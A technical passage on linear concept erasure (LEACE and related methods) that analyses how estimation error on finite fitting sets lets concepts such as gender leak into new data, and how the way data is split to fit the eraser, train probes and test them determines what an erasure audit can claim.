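
Random-matrix theory describes such expressions when d and n are both large. *Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix* (2013) proves, for example, that the Frobenius norm of the inverse sample covariance (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) converges as d and n grow in a fixed ratio. For Gaussian data with identity covariance, δ̂ᵀS_w⁻¹δ̂ is close to |δ̂|²/(1 − d/n), and δ̂ᵀS_w⁻²δ̂ is close to |δ̂|²/(1 − d/n)³.

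If the true covariance were known, the score would have variance 1/|δ̂|² on both kinds of points. Estimating it multiplies this by 1 − d/n on fitting points and divides it by 1 − d/n on new points. New scores therefore vary more than fitting scores by the factor

$$\frac{1}{(1-d/n)^2}.$$

The table shows both variances as multiples of the known-covariance value. The last column gives the reference AUROC that error in the class means produces for a strong concept with balanced classes. When d is large, this AUROC depends only on the number of samples per dimension.

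| Samples per dimension | Average weight on a point's own label | Score variance, fitting points | Score variance, new points | New divided by fitting | AUROC from error in the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 11 | 121 | 0.91 |

At n = 2d, the score varies four times as much on new points as on fitting points because of the small eigenvalues of the sample covariance. When every true eigenvalue is 1 and n = 2d, the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9, and inverting the smallest ones magnifies the noise in those directions more than tenfold.

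The extra variance ends up in the erased vectors. With the true covariance, in these coordinates, LEACE leaves no variation along δ̂. An estimated covariance includes accidental correlations from the fitting set, so the eraser leaves a random mixture of the other coordinates along δ̂. On new points this mixture has variance (d/n)/(1 − d/n), which is 0.11 at ten samples per dimension and 1 at two. With two samples per dimension, the erased vectors therefore vary as much along δ̂ within each class as they did before erasure.

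This mixture doesn't help an unpenalised linear probe, which can already use the other coordinates. It does affect a network layer trained on unerased vectors, because that layer still gives the direction its old weight. For gender, this affects one direction out of 768, so the total damage stays modest until n is very close to d, but for 28 professions it affects 27 directions.

Mean error becomes a problem at much larger sample sizes than covariance error. At ten samples per dimension, the reference AUROC is already 0.67, while the spread of the scores is only slightly off. The two errors also depend on different sample counts. The covariance estimate pools both classes, so having few positives affects it little if the classes have the same covariance. In the chest radiographs of He and colleagues, for example, the fitting set for patients without a collapsed lung held about 9,200 images,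 or 12 per dimension. Estimating the covariance from those images alone would give a ratio of about 1.2 between new and fitting variance. But the estimated difference between the class means depends on only about 100 positives.

### As many dimensions as samples

When the fitting set contains no more than d + 1 vectors, a linear function with a constant term can fit any set of labels exactly, unless some of the vectors happen to be linearly related. Then ẑ equals the true label on every fitting point and R² is 1, so LEACE changes each fitting point to

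$$r(x_i) = x_i - (Z_i - p)\,\hat\delta.$$

The shift depends only on the label. With balanced classes, every woman's vector moves by −δ̂/2 and every man's by +δ̂/2. S has no inverse when n ≤ d, but the pseudoinverse in the LEACE formula gives the same result. Labels can also be exactly predictable for other reasons. In the four-biography example, the label is x₂ − x₁, so the eraser shifts both women by (0, −1) and both men by (0, 1).

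This edit is the same as oracle LEACE (O-LEACE), a separate method described in a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the package. O-LEACE uses the true label of every vector it edits. It regresses the vectors on the labels, the reverse of the usual direction, then subtracts the predictions and adds a constant that preserves the overall mean. EleutherAI proves that no other edit that removes the covariance with the label changes the vectors less.

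O-LEACE makes a smaller edit than LEACE because it uses the labels. From the expression for the score, the average squared change that LEACE makes to its fitting set is 1/R² times that of O-LEACE. For balanced classes one standard deviation apart and a large fitting set, R² is 0.2, so LEACE's average squared change is five times as large. When LEACE fits the labels exactly, the two edits are the same size, because LEACE is then using the labels too.

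New points have no stored label, so the eraser has to estimate one. When it is fitted on 384 balanced biographies with 768 dimensions, a true covariance equal to the identity, and classes two standard deviations apart, the score of every fitting point is exactly +½ or −½. On new biographies, the score averages about +1/6 for women and −1/6 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Its sign matches the person's gender about 66 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the best linear classifier for these classes. The eraser therefore often shifts new biographies in the wrong direction, and usually by the wrong amount.

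### How a label-dependent edit can add information

EleutherAI warns that O-LEACE can increase the nonlinear information about a concept while removing all the linear information. For example, suppose a coordinate is 1 for 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men, and 0 for everyone else. Guessing gender from it is right 60 percent of the time. The class means differ by 0.2, so with balanced classes O-LEACE subtracts 0.1 from every woman's value and adds 0.1 to every man's. Women then have values of -0.1 or 0.9 and men have 0.1 or 1.1, so a nonlinear classifier can identify gender every time.

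After the edit, women have the values −0.1 and 0.9, and men have 0.1 and 1.1. Both classes average 0.5, so a linear probe can't improve on guessing. But a classifier that checks which of the four values occurs is now right every time.

Real representations rarely have such coarse values. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, subtracting the true mean difference makes their distributions identical, so no information remains. How much information O-LEACE adds depends on the finer shape of the data. In preliminary experiments, for which it gives no figures, EleutherAI found that deep networks trained from scratch on O-LEACE data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. It therefore advises against training deep networks on such data and suggests O-LEACE for frozen models, which cannot adapt to the traces that the edit leaves.

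EleutherAI argues from the data processing inequality that ordinary LEACE "should be safe to use in any context", because a fixed function of a vector cannot contain more information about the label than the vector itself. The argument is sound for new points, since the eraser is fixed before it is applied to them.

It does not cover the fitting points in the same way, because their labels helped to determine the function. When d is at least n, the eraser's output on each fitting point equals the O-LEACE output, including any nonlinear trace of the label. The effect weakens with more samples, but at two samples per dimension, half of the regression's prediction for a fitting point still comes, on average, from its own label.

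A linear classifier trained on the erased fitting points can't use these traces. A neural network may learn them and then predict gender better on the fitting points than on new ones, where the shifts are only noisy guesses. A network trained on the fitting points to predict profession can also rely on patterns that are absent from new vectors. If n is not many times larger than d, training nonlinear models on samples that were not used to fit the eraser avoids both problems.

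### Covariance shrinkage

Statisticians have a standard remedy for an unstable covariance estimate. Shrinkage replaces S with a weighted average of S and a multiple of the identity matrix I:

$$S_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\, m\, I, \qquad m = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}.$$

Here tr(S) is the sum of the coordinates' variances, so m is the average variance, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue λ of S becomes (1 − α)λ + αm. Eigenvalues below m rise, those above m fall, and zeros become αm, so the resulting matrix has an inverse even if there are fewer samples than dimensions.

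In the four-biography example, m is 1.5. The table shows what the eraser does as α grows.

| α | Erased vector | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (x₁, x₁) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (x₁, 0.4x₁) | 1.36 |
| 1 | (x₁, 0) | 2 |

With α = 0 this is LEACE, and with α = 1 it is Mean Projection, which here just sets the second coordinate to zero. LEACE makes the smallest edit on these four points, so any shrinkage makes the edit larger. Shrinkage is worthwhile when the correlations in S are partly accidental and reducing their influence makes the eraser work better on new points.

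In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed a formula that calculates α from the data. It chooses the α that minimises the mean squared error between the shrunk matrix and the true covariance, according to *Covariance estimation* in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn. In *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator* (2013), Bodnar, Gupta and Parolya pursue a similar goal without assuming a particular distribution. Their estimator has the smallest error of any linear shrinkage estimator in the limit where d and n grow together, including when d exceeds n.

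Both methods aim for an accurate covariance matrix, but the eraser uses the inverse of that matrix. An error of 0.1 in an eigenvalue hardly changes the inverse if the eigenvalue is 10, but changes it a great deal if the eigenvalue is 0.2. *Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator for Large Dimensional Precision Matrix* derives a shrinkage formula for the inverse, which suits the eraser better, though it still does not minimise the size of the eraser's edit on new points.

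EleutherAI's concept-erasure package can shrink its covariance estimate with the formula of Bodnar and colleagues, although its README doesn't mention this. Two studies that both use LEACE may therefore estimate the covariance differently, so it helps if they report the package version and settings.

Shrinkage does not change the linear leakage described in the earlier sections. With any invertible covariance matrix in place of S, the eraser still moves points parallel to δ̂ and maps δ̂ to zero, so it deletes the same direction. If shrinkage recovered the true covariance exactly in the example with 384 biographies, the variance of the score on new points would halve, and the score's sign would match gender 72 percent of the time instead of 66. But with or without shrinkage, the classes would be 1.6 standard deviations apart along the best available direction, compared with 2 before erasure.

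For the same reason, a test on the fitting set cannot help to choose α. One such test, in the README, fits an eraser on 2,048 vectors with 128 dimensions, trains a logistic regression on the same vectors after erasure, and checks that every weight is smaller than 0.0001. An eraser passes this test for every α.

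## Which data fit the eraser, train the probe and test it

An audit of an eraser uses labelled data to fit the eraser, train a probe on the erased vectors, and test that probe. Ordinary machine learning needs only a training set and a test set because only the classifier can overfit, but in an erasure audit the eraser can overfit too. An eraser fitted on 10,000 balanced samples in 768 dimensions leaves the classes about 0.55 standard deviations apart on new data. Depending on how the researchers divide their data, a probe can detect that gap, miss it, or score well below chance.

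### One set for the eraser and the probe

Suppose a researcher splits the biographies into a training part and a test part, as is usual, fits LEACE on the training part, trains a logistic probe for gender on the same vectors after erasure, and tests the probe on the test part. The probe will score at chance whatever the eraser does to new data, even though the test biographies were held out.

The best linear probe trained on an erased fitting set is a constant. It gives every new biography the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5 on any test set. In the four-biography example, the true means of new biographies still differ by (0.2, 0.2) after erasure, but a constant probe cannot detect this difference.

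Testing the probe on the fitting set itself also gives 0.5, so the held-out test set has added no information about the eraser.

The result holds under the usual variations in training. A penalty on squared weights also favours zero weights, and weighting the classes equally changes nothing because the proof treats each class separately. He and colleagues trained such a probe with both the penalty and equal class weighting, in double precision and with a very strict stopping rule. Its AUROC was exactly 0.5 for every image model, attribute and fold of their data.

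Careless training doesn't help the probe detect the residual either. A probe that starts from random weights and stops early keeps a direction unrelated to the residual. Along a random direction, the classes in the 768-dimensional example typically differ by about 0.02 standard deviations, which moves the AUROC by less than 0.01. A neural network trained on the erased fitting set can find nonlinear signal, but the set has no difference in class means for it to learn from.

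Naowarat and colleagues ran this arrangement deliberately for comparison and call it the overfitting setup. They fitted LEACE for speaker identity on the same frames that trained the probe, then tested on other frames from the same 40 speakers. Accuracy was 2.7 percent, the share of the most common speaker, against 54.4 percent when they fitted the eraser on 40 different speakers. They point out that the 2.7 percent agrees with the theorem, but it would have been the same even if the test frames had contained a lot of speaker information. The 54.4 percent does measure leakage, though it combines estimation error with the separate difficulty of erasing speakers who were not in the eraser's fitting data.

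### What the earlier erasure papers did

According to Naowarat and colleagues, two of the papers that fitted the eraser and trained the probe on the same samples are *LEACE* and *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), which introduced the R-LACE eraser.

R-LACE finds its projection through a game in which a linear predictor and the projection alternate gradient steps. The predictor's steps lower its loss at predicting the concept, and the projection's steps raise that loss. Both use the same vectors and labels throughout, which is a legitimate way to fit an eraser. The problem arises when the probe used to show that the erasure worked also trains on those vectors.

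*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits an eraser by training linear classifiers for the concept. After training each classifier, INLP projects the vectors onto its nullspace, the set of directions that don't affect its output. A new classifier can often still recover the concept, because several directions may carry part of it, so INLP repeats the process on the projected vectors. If the loop ends when the newest classifier falls to chance on its own training vectors, that shows only that the concept has been erased from the fitting set.

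This tests the INLP algorithm, since no formula guarantees that a given number of rounds will suffice. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds to remove part-of-speech tags from BERT and still found classification accuracy above the share of the most common tag. LEACE is guaranteed to pass the same test, apart from bugs and rounding errors.

This affects how to read the comparison of the three methods in *LEACE*. Belrose and colleagues measured how well logistic regression recovers gender from the erased biographies, and reported that only LEACE reached random accuracy with a small edit, with R-LACE close behind. They do not specify which biographies they used to train the classifiers. If they fitted the eraser and trained the classifiers on the same biographies, as Naowarat and colleagues say, LEACE's score was guaranteed in advance, while the scores of R-LACE and INLP depended on how well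 their optimisation had worked. The comparison of edit sizes and running times is unaffected. When Naowarat and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with separate sets, the probe reached 58.6 percent accuracy, against a majority share of 53.5 percent.

When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from language models, they held out a second slice of text as large as the fitting set and used it to measure the models' loss at predicting text. That loss cannot show whether a new probe could still recover the tags.

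### Fitting the eraser on all the data

A researcher may also fit the eraser on every labelled sample and then cross-validate the probe on the same data, testing it on each fifth after training it on the other four. The probe's training data then excludes its test points, but the eraser was fitted on them.

The consequences follow from the definitions, and the first step needs no assumption about how the vectors are distributed. Let each test fold contain a fraction f of each class. Write Δ_train and Δ_test for the differences between the class means of the erased vectors in the two parts. The difference over the whole dataset is their weighted average, and the eraser has made it zero:

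$$(1-f)\,\Delta_{\text{train}} + f\,\Delta_{\text{test}} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_{\text{test}} = -\frac{1-f}{f}\,\Delta_{\text{train}}.$$

If the researcher splits the data into halves, the class differences in the two halves cancel exactly. With five folds, the difference in the test fold is four times as long as the one in the other four folds and points the opposite way.

A linear probe that has learned anything gives women a higher average score than men in its training data, since otherwise a constant score would do at least as well. It therefore gives women a lower average score than men in the test fold. This reversal happens for every concept and dataset, as long as the folds keep the class proportions.

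In the four-biography example, suppose the training part contains the medical woman, now at (1, 1), and the legal man, now at (−1, −1). The probe learns that large coordinates mean a woman. The test part contains the medical man at (1, 1) and the legal woman at (−1, −1), so the probe gets both wrong.

To see how far below chance the score falls, assume Gaussian classes in coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity, and a probe that scores vectors along Δ_train. With N samples in total,

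$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}\cdot\frac{d-1}{2\,N\,p(1-p)}}\right).$$

For 768 dimensions and 10,000 balanced samples, this is 0.35 with two halves, 0.22 with five folds and 0.12 with ten. These figures don't depend on the strength of the concept, so they also hold for coin-toss labels. They move towards 0.5 as N grows.

An AUROC of 0.22 is below chance, but it still reveals information about the labels. Someone who knows the labels of four fifths of the samples, and knows that the eraser was fitted on all of them, can reverse the probe's ranking and get an AUROC of 0.78 on the rest. This works because the eraser used the labels of the test fold, and a trace of them remains in its output. The leak matters for privacy because He and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the sensitive attribute for some of the released samples. When they fitted erasers on the embeddings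 to be released, they left the attacker's own samples out of the fit, which prevents the reversal.

Neuroimaging researchers use a closely related procedure to keep a nuisance variable from influencing an analysis of brain scans. They regress the brain data on the variable and keep the residuals, which is the same arithmetic as O-LEACE with the nuisance variable in place of the concept. If they ran the regression once on the whole dataset, the training and test parts' covariances with the nuisance variable would again have to cancel. Predictions of anything correlated with that variable could then be partly reversed.

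*Family lexicon*, a study that used language models to predict brain responses to the names of people and places, took the usual precaution. It could not match personally familiar names for length when choosing them, so it regressed the brain data on name length, fitting the regression to only the training items in each split and applying it to both the training and test items. It held out two items at a time. With test sets that small, (1 − f)/f is at its largest, so a single regression on the whole dataset would have done the most harm.

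Fitting the removal step inside each training part prevents the reversal, but for concept erasure it brings back the earlier problem. A probe trained on the same four fifths of the data as the eraser becomes a constant and scores 0.5. The probe can detect leakage only if it is trained on labelled samples that the eraser has not used.

### Three disjoint sets

Naowarat and colleagues divide their data into separate sets for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing it, because both the eraser and the probe have to generalise in an audit. For the biographies, they use the dataset's own training, development and test sets, respectively. For speech, they fit the eraser on the five hours of recordings described earlier. They then train the probe on 70 percent of the frames from each of 40 other speakers, 240 minutes in all, and test it on the remaining 100 minutes.

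He and colleagues use a similar split within five-fold cross-validation. Each fold serves once as the test set. They divide the other four folds into part A, with 80 percent of the people, and part B, with 20 percent, and set aside a tenth of each part as validation data for choosing between models. The percentages in the table are calculated from these fractions as shares of the whole dataset.

| Model | Training data | Validation data | Evaluation data |
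|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | A (58%) | none | none |
| In-sample probe for the concept | A (58%) | none | A (58%) |
| Probes for the permitted task | A (58%) | A (6%) | Test fold (20%) |
| Attackers, who predict the concept | B (14%) | B (2%) | Test fold (20%) |

Only the attackers measure leakage on new data. The in-sample probe repeats the usual audit for comparison. The probes for the permitted task, such as diagnosing a collapsed lung, use the same data as the eraser. This is unlikely to distort their results much, because A holds about 14 samples per dimension for the radiographs, and at that ratio a fitting point's own label gets only about 7 percent of the weight in the regression used to compute its edit.

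Each split leaves fewer samples, and rare classes run short first. He and colleagues therefore required at least 30 examples of each class in the attacker's training data and at least 20 in the validation sets. To measure how far above 0.5 an AUROC can rise by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the sensitive labels in the attacker's training data among patients with the same diagnosis and retrained the attacker. They took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting AUROCs as the noise level, with a margin of at least 0.02 above 0.5. The margin was 0.023 for CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and 0.079 for the radiographs, where tubes are rare. An AUROC of 0.55 would therefore exceed the noise level for the photographs but not for the radiographs.

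Test data can also influence a result when a researcher compares ten erasers on the test set and reports the best, which in effect uses that set for fitting. For the CelebA experiments, He and colleagues did their exploratory work on 20 percent of the people and set the rest aside until they had fixed their hypotheses. They set aside no radiographs in this way, and had already used the radiographs in some exploratory runs.

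### How much of the residual a probe can find

Even with three disjoint sets, the AUROC understates the linear signal that the eraser left, because a real probe has to estimate the direction of the residual from m labelled samples. The assumptions behind the reference AUROC determine how much of this signal the probe finds when there are many dimensions and both sets have the same share p of positives.

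Work in coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity, and let r be the residual mean difference, with squared length (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)). In its own m samples, the probe observes r̂, which is r plus noise. The noise has d − 1 coordinates, each with variance 1/(mp(1 − p)). If the probe scores vectors along r̂, the classes in new data lie r·r̂/|r̂| apart. The product r·r̂ averages |r|², and |r̂|² averages |r|² plus the noise. The squared separation is therefore about

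$$\frac{|r|^4}{|r|^2 + \frac{d-1}{m\,p(1-p)}} = |r|^2\,\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

The equality holds because |r|² is proportional to 1/n and the noise is proportional to 1/m, with the same constant. A probe trained on as many samples as the eraser recovers half of the squared separation. If the eraser gets four fifths of the samples and the probe gets one fifth, the probe recovers one fifth, however large the dataset is. He et al. use this split.

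The table applies the formula to an eraser fitted on 10,000 balanced samples with 768 dimensions. The last column is for a probe that must also estimate the covariance from its m samples, as unpenalised logistic regression in effect does. Estimating the covariance multiplies the squared separation by a further 1 − d/m, by the same random-matrix results as in the previous section.

| Probe-training samples m | Share of squared separation found | AUROC, covariance known | AUROC, covariance estimated |
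|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The eraser is the same in every row. An auditor with 1,000 samples for the probe might report 0.52 and call it chance, while one with 40,000 would report 0.64. So two studies may report different leakage for the same eraser only because they split their data differently.

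An auditor can partly undo the effect by converting the AUROC to a separation, multiplying it by √((n + m)/m) and converting back. With 2,500 probe samples and a known covariance, this turns 0.57 back into 0.65. The correction relies on its assumptions, and it doesn't fully explain the chest radiograph results. For patients without a collapsed lung, allowing for the attacker's small sample lowers the earlier reference AUROC of 0.98 to about 0.81, still well above the attacker's 0.65. One likely reason is that the attacker used the same weights for patients with and without a collapsed lung. Patients without one supplied only about an eighth of the attacker's positive examples, so the weights mostly reflected the other group.

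The auditor can also measure the residual without training a probe. They split the held-out samples in half, compute the difference between the erased class means in each half, and take the inner product of the two differences. This is the unbiased estimate described earlier, applied to the residual. In the example, 2,500 held-out samples give 0.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.10. One standard deviation either way corresponds to a reference AUROC between 0.63 and 0.67. The calculation needs no separate test set, but it does need a good estimate of the within-class covariance, which can come from the eraser's fitting set. The result describes what an attacker with unlimited data could achieve, so it complements the probe's AUROC.

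### Splitting by person

When several samples come from one person, disjoint sets of samples are not enough. The people have to be disjoint too.

In the earlier example of erasing speaker gender, with 900,000 frames from 40 speakers and one percent of the variance common to all frames of a speaker, the reference AUROC on new speakers was 0.73. If the frames for training and testing the probe come from the same 40 speakers instead, the reference falls to 0.52. The eraser's estimate includes the accidental differences between these 20 women and these 20 men, and the same differences are present in the test frames, so the eraser removes them. The only estimation error left comes from the noise of individual frames. The audit would therefore suggest nearly perfect erasure, even though a probe can still detect gender in new speakers' vectors.

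Sharing speakers only between the probe's training set and the test set raises the reference instead. If the probe trains and tests on a second group of 40 speakers, it can learn whatever happens to separate the women from the men in that group. Those differences add to the residual and bring the reference to 0.81. With three separate groups of 40, the probe finds half of the squared residual and scores about 0.67. All these figures are calculated under the earlier simple model.

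He et al. keep all images of a person together, both in the folds and in the division into A and B, grouping by patient for the radiographs and by identity for CelebA. The sealed part of CelebA has about 20 photographs of each person, and labels such as "male" hardly change between photographs of the same person. He et al. also resample whole patients or identities, with replacement, to compute confidence intervals.

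In the speech experiments of Naowarat and colleagues, the probe's training and test frames come from the same speakers, none of whom were used to fit the eraser. This overlap is unavoidable when the probe predicts speaker identity, because a probe can only recognise speakers it has trained on. When the probe predicts speech sounds, the shared voices should matter less, because they mostly cancel in the differences between class means.

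### What each protocol allows one to claim

Researchers who say they "removed" a concept usually rely on a probe that scored at chance. The table gives the strongest claim that such a score supports for each way of splitting the data.

| Data for the eraser | Data for the probe | Test data | What a score at chance supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting set | Fitting set | Fitting set | "The eraser equalised the class means of its fitting set." |
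| Fitting set | Fitting set | New samples | The same statement, and nothing about the new samples |
| Fitting set | Second set | Third set | "This probe, trained on m samples, did not predict the concept on new data from the same source." |
| All samples | Part of them | The rest | No statement about leakage, because the expected score is below chance |

Only the third row concerns new data, and its claim is limited. He et al. note that a held-out probe measures linear predictability for the probe tested and doesn't establish guardedness on new data. A probe may score at chance because it failed to exploit a signal that is present. The claim should therefore give n, m, the type of probe and the margin that shuffled labels produce. It can extend to new patients or speakers only if the sets had none in common. "No linear classifier can recover the concept" applies only to the fitting set unless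 the residual itself has been measured and found negligible.

A score above chance supports a firmer conclusion. If a linear probe reaches an AUROC of 0.57 on a third set, well outside the margin, the erased vectors predict the concept on new data, and a probe with more training samples would probably do better. The score alone does not identify the cause, as the first section explained. Under the first two rows, a logistic probe above chance points to a bug or to training that stopped too early.

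## How much leaks on new data: measurements in text, speech and images

In language, speech and image models, linear probes trained on data that the eraser had not seen usually beat chance, but by widely varying margins. Leakage is close to what the residual formula predicts from the number of samples and dimensions for face photographs, but many times larger for a fine-tuned language model and a speech model.

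Researchers saw the effect in 2023 while comparing ways of finding concept directions in Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta chat model with 4,096 numbers per vector. They used the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of sentences where one describes a more pleasant situation than the other. They split about 13,700 training pairs in half, found a direction on one half and deleted it from the vectors. They then trained a linear classifier to pick the more pleasant sentence. After LEACE, a classifier trained on the half that supplied the direction scored at chance, about 50 percent. A classifier trained on the other half scored above 50 percent, which the researchers likened to the removal step overfitting its own training data. Deleting the difference between the class means gave the same pattern.

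If each pair counts as one sample, the eraser was fitted on about 6,850 samples in 4,096 dimensions, or 1.7 per dimension. The formula predicts a large effect at that ratio, with a reference AUROC of 0.86. Almost any account of estimation error would also predict leakage with so few samples, so the experiment shows that the residual exists but doesn't test the formula closely. The later measurements use much larger fitting sets.

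### Five erasers on the same data

Naowarat and colleagues compared five erasers on their three disjoint sets. They erased gender and profession from BERT's vectors of the biographies, and speech sounds (phones) from HuBERT's vectors of recorded speech.

Two of the erasers delete the directions that a classifier's weights span. One uses multinomial logistic regression, and the other uses linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which looks for directions that separate the classes relative to their spread. The other three erasers work from class means. They are CPCA, which deletes the space that the class means span, COV, which is called SAL in the earlier comparison with LEACE, and LEACE. As a baseline, the researchers also deleted random directions.

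The table shows the accuracy, in percent, with which a linear probe predicts the concept on new data after erasure. The fine-tuned BERT had extra training to predict profession, and its figures are averages over five models fine-tuned with different random seeds.

| Eraser | Gender, pretrained BERT | Gender, fine-tuned BERT | Profession, pretrained BERT | Profession, fine-tuned BERT | Phones, HuBERT |
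|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 96.1 | 74.7 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Random directions | 99.1 | 96.1 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Logistic regression | 98.7 | 92.7 | 63.8 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| LDA | 99.0 | 94.1 | 63.0 | 84.2 | 86.0 |
| CPCA | 58.2 | 66.6 | 29.8 | 37.9 | 29.6 |
| COV | 58.6 | 67.8 | 30.0 | 37.9 | 29.6 |
| LEACE | 58.6 | 68.5 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 29.6 |
| Majority class | 53.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 7.8 |

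The classifier-based erasers hardly erase anything, and more fitting data would not help, because they leak even on the fitting set, where there is no sampling error. The direction that best separates two classes is generally not the direction in which their means differ. In the four-biography example, the label is x₂ − x₁, so the best separating direction is (−1, 1). Deleting it with an orthogonal projection changes the mean difference from (0, 2) to (1, 1), which a probe can still use.

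The three mean-based erasers, COV, LEACE and CPCA, leak almost equally. Theory predicts equal leakage for COV and LEACE because they delete the same directions, and the result of an unpenalised linear probe depends only on which directions are deleted. CPCA's result differs slightly, perhaps because it does not subtract the overall mean first and so deletes one more direction. The largest gap between COV and LEACE, 0.7 points for gender in the fine-tuned model, is small enough to come from details of the probe's training.

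This near-tie rules out errors in the covariance matrix of the vectors as the reason both LEACE and COV leak, because COV never uses that matrix. The leakage must come from the class means or from how the probe uses them.

### Gender and profession in pretrained BERT

Testing the formula on the biographies requires n and p. *MUtE* (2026) lists 255,710 training, 39,369 validation and 98,344 test biographies for the version of the dataset common in erasure research. The original paper, *Bias in Bios* (2019), gives 258,370 for the training set, so the choice of version changes n by only about 1 percent. According to *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), 53.7 percent of the biographies describe men and 46.3 percent women.

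With 768 dimensions, these figures give 333 samples per dimension, a squared residual of 0.012 and a reference AUROC of 0.53. If both classes are Gaussian, a probe given the direction of the residual would be right 53.8 percent of the time, against 53.5 percent for always guessing "man". A probe that has to learn the direction from 39,369 biographies should do no better than always guessing "man".

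The measured accuracy was 58.6 percent. On a test set of 98,344, the standard error of an accuracy near one half is about 0.16 points, so chance variation in the test sample does not explain the five-point gap.

Under the same Gaussian assumption, 58.6 percent accuracy with these class shares requires a separation of 0.41 standard deviations along the probe's direction, or 0.17 squared. Correcting for the noise in the probe's estimate of the direction, as in the previous section, gives a true squared residual of about 0.23. This is 19 times the formula's prediction, as if the eraser had been fitted on 14,000 independent biographies instead of 255,710.

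Correlation between samples is an unlikely explanation. The dataset draws on sixteen web crawls, so some biographies may share a template or an author. But the dataset is split within each occupation. If biographies were assigned at random, texts from one website ended up in all three sets, and the eraser was fitted on data that included that site's peculiarities. As with the speakers in the previous section, this overlap lowers the measured leakage.

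Two explanations remain. The mean difference in the training set may differ from the one in the other two sets for a reason other than sampling noise, or the vectors may have a shape that turns a small mean difference into a large gain in accuracy. The published accuracies aren't enough to distinguish between them.

Profession gives the opposite result, with leakage of 30.0 percent, exactly the share of professors. Accuracy is too blunt a measure here to show that erasure was perfect. The predicted residual between-class variance is 0.078. If all 28 professions were equally common, a probe given the residual direction would separate two of them with an AUROC of about 0.61. The AUROC is higher for rare professions. *Bias in Bios* contains 118,400 professors and 1,406 rappers, of whom about 77,000 and 900 are in the training set. With these training counts, the formula gives a reference AUROC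 of 0.74 for telling rappers from professors after erasure.

This signal does not improve a probe's accuracy. Rappers make up about 0.35 percent of the biographies, so the evidence would have to be very strong before "rapper" became a better guess than "professor". The 30.0 percent accuracy therefore shows that the remaining signal is too weak to make another profession a better guess than the most common one. Testing whether the erased vectors still reveal rare professions would require an AUROC for each profession.

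### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning BERT on profession raised the leakage after LEACE from 58.6 to 68.5 percent for gender, and from 30.0 to 38.0 percent for profession.

Fine-tuning did not change the biographies, their labels, the three sets or the number of dimensions. The strong-signal formula depends only on these, so it predicts the same residual before and after fine-tuning. For gender, the squared residual implied by 68.5 percent is about 0.98. That is 81 times the prediction, and the size expected from an eraser fitted on about 3,100 independent biographies.

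A stronger gender signal cannot be the cause either. On the unerased vectors, probes predicted gender slightly less accurately after fine-tuning (96.1 percent, down from 99.1), and according to the theory, a weaker concept leaves an equal or smaller residual.

Naowarat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes how the concepts occupy the space and may increase redundancy, with several directions carrying the same information. Redundancy explains why classifier-based erasers fail, since they delete one copy and leave the others. It does not by itself explain why LEACE leaks, because LEACE equalizes the class means on its fitting sample, which blocks every linear probe there however many copies there were. Redundant copies can cause LEACE to leak only if their class means differ again on new data.

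A likelier cause is that the fitting set and the new data no longer follow the same distribution. Someone who fine-tunes a model on the dataset normally uses its training biographies, and Naowarat and colleagues fitted the eraser on those same biographies. If the model was fine-tuned on them here, it had already been trained on the correct profession for every biography in the fitting set. Fine-tuning pulls the vectors of examples with the same label together, and it does so more reliably for training examples than for new ones.

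This would produce a gender residual as well as a profession residual. More women than men are nurses, for example, so part of the difference between the gender means is a difference between professions. If the professions are further apart in the training vectors than in new ones, this part is larger in the fitting set, and the estimated gender direction tilts towards the difference between professions. The eraser then deletes a slightly wrong direction, and fitting it on more fine-tuning examples would reproduce the same tilt.

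This explanation can be tested with little compute. If it is right, an eraser fitted on biographies not used in fine-tuning should leak much less, even with far fewer of them. One could fit the eraser on the 39,369 validation biographies and train the probe on half of the test set. Under the formula, the smaller fitting set raises the squared residual from 0.012 to 0.078, still far below 0.98. If leakage stayed near 68 percent, exposure to the training data would not be the cause.

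The result matters beyond this dataset because people often want to remove a concept from a model they have already fine-tuned for a task. The labeled vectors they have at hand come from the model's training data, and these may be the wrong ones for fitting the eraser.

### Phones in HuBERT

After erasure, the gap between probe accuracy and the share of the most common class is largest in speech. A linear probe identified the phone in a frame of audio 29.6 percent of the time after LEACE, compared with 87.8 percent without erasure and 7.8 percent for always guessing the most common phone. The audio comes from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The probe chose among 39 phones, all of which occurred in all three sets.

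Based on the raw count of 900,000 frames, or 1,170 per dimension, this leakage should be very small. The predicted residual between-class variance is 38 × 730 / 900,000, or 0.031. If the 39 phones were equally common, a probe using the exact residual means would reach about 3.7 percent accuracy, compared with 2.6 percent by chance.

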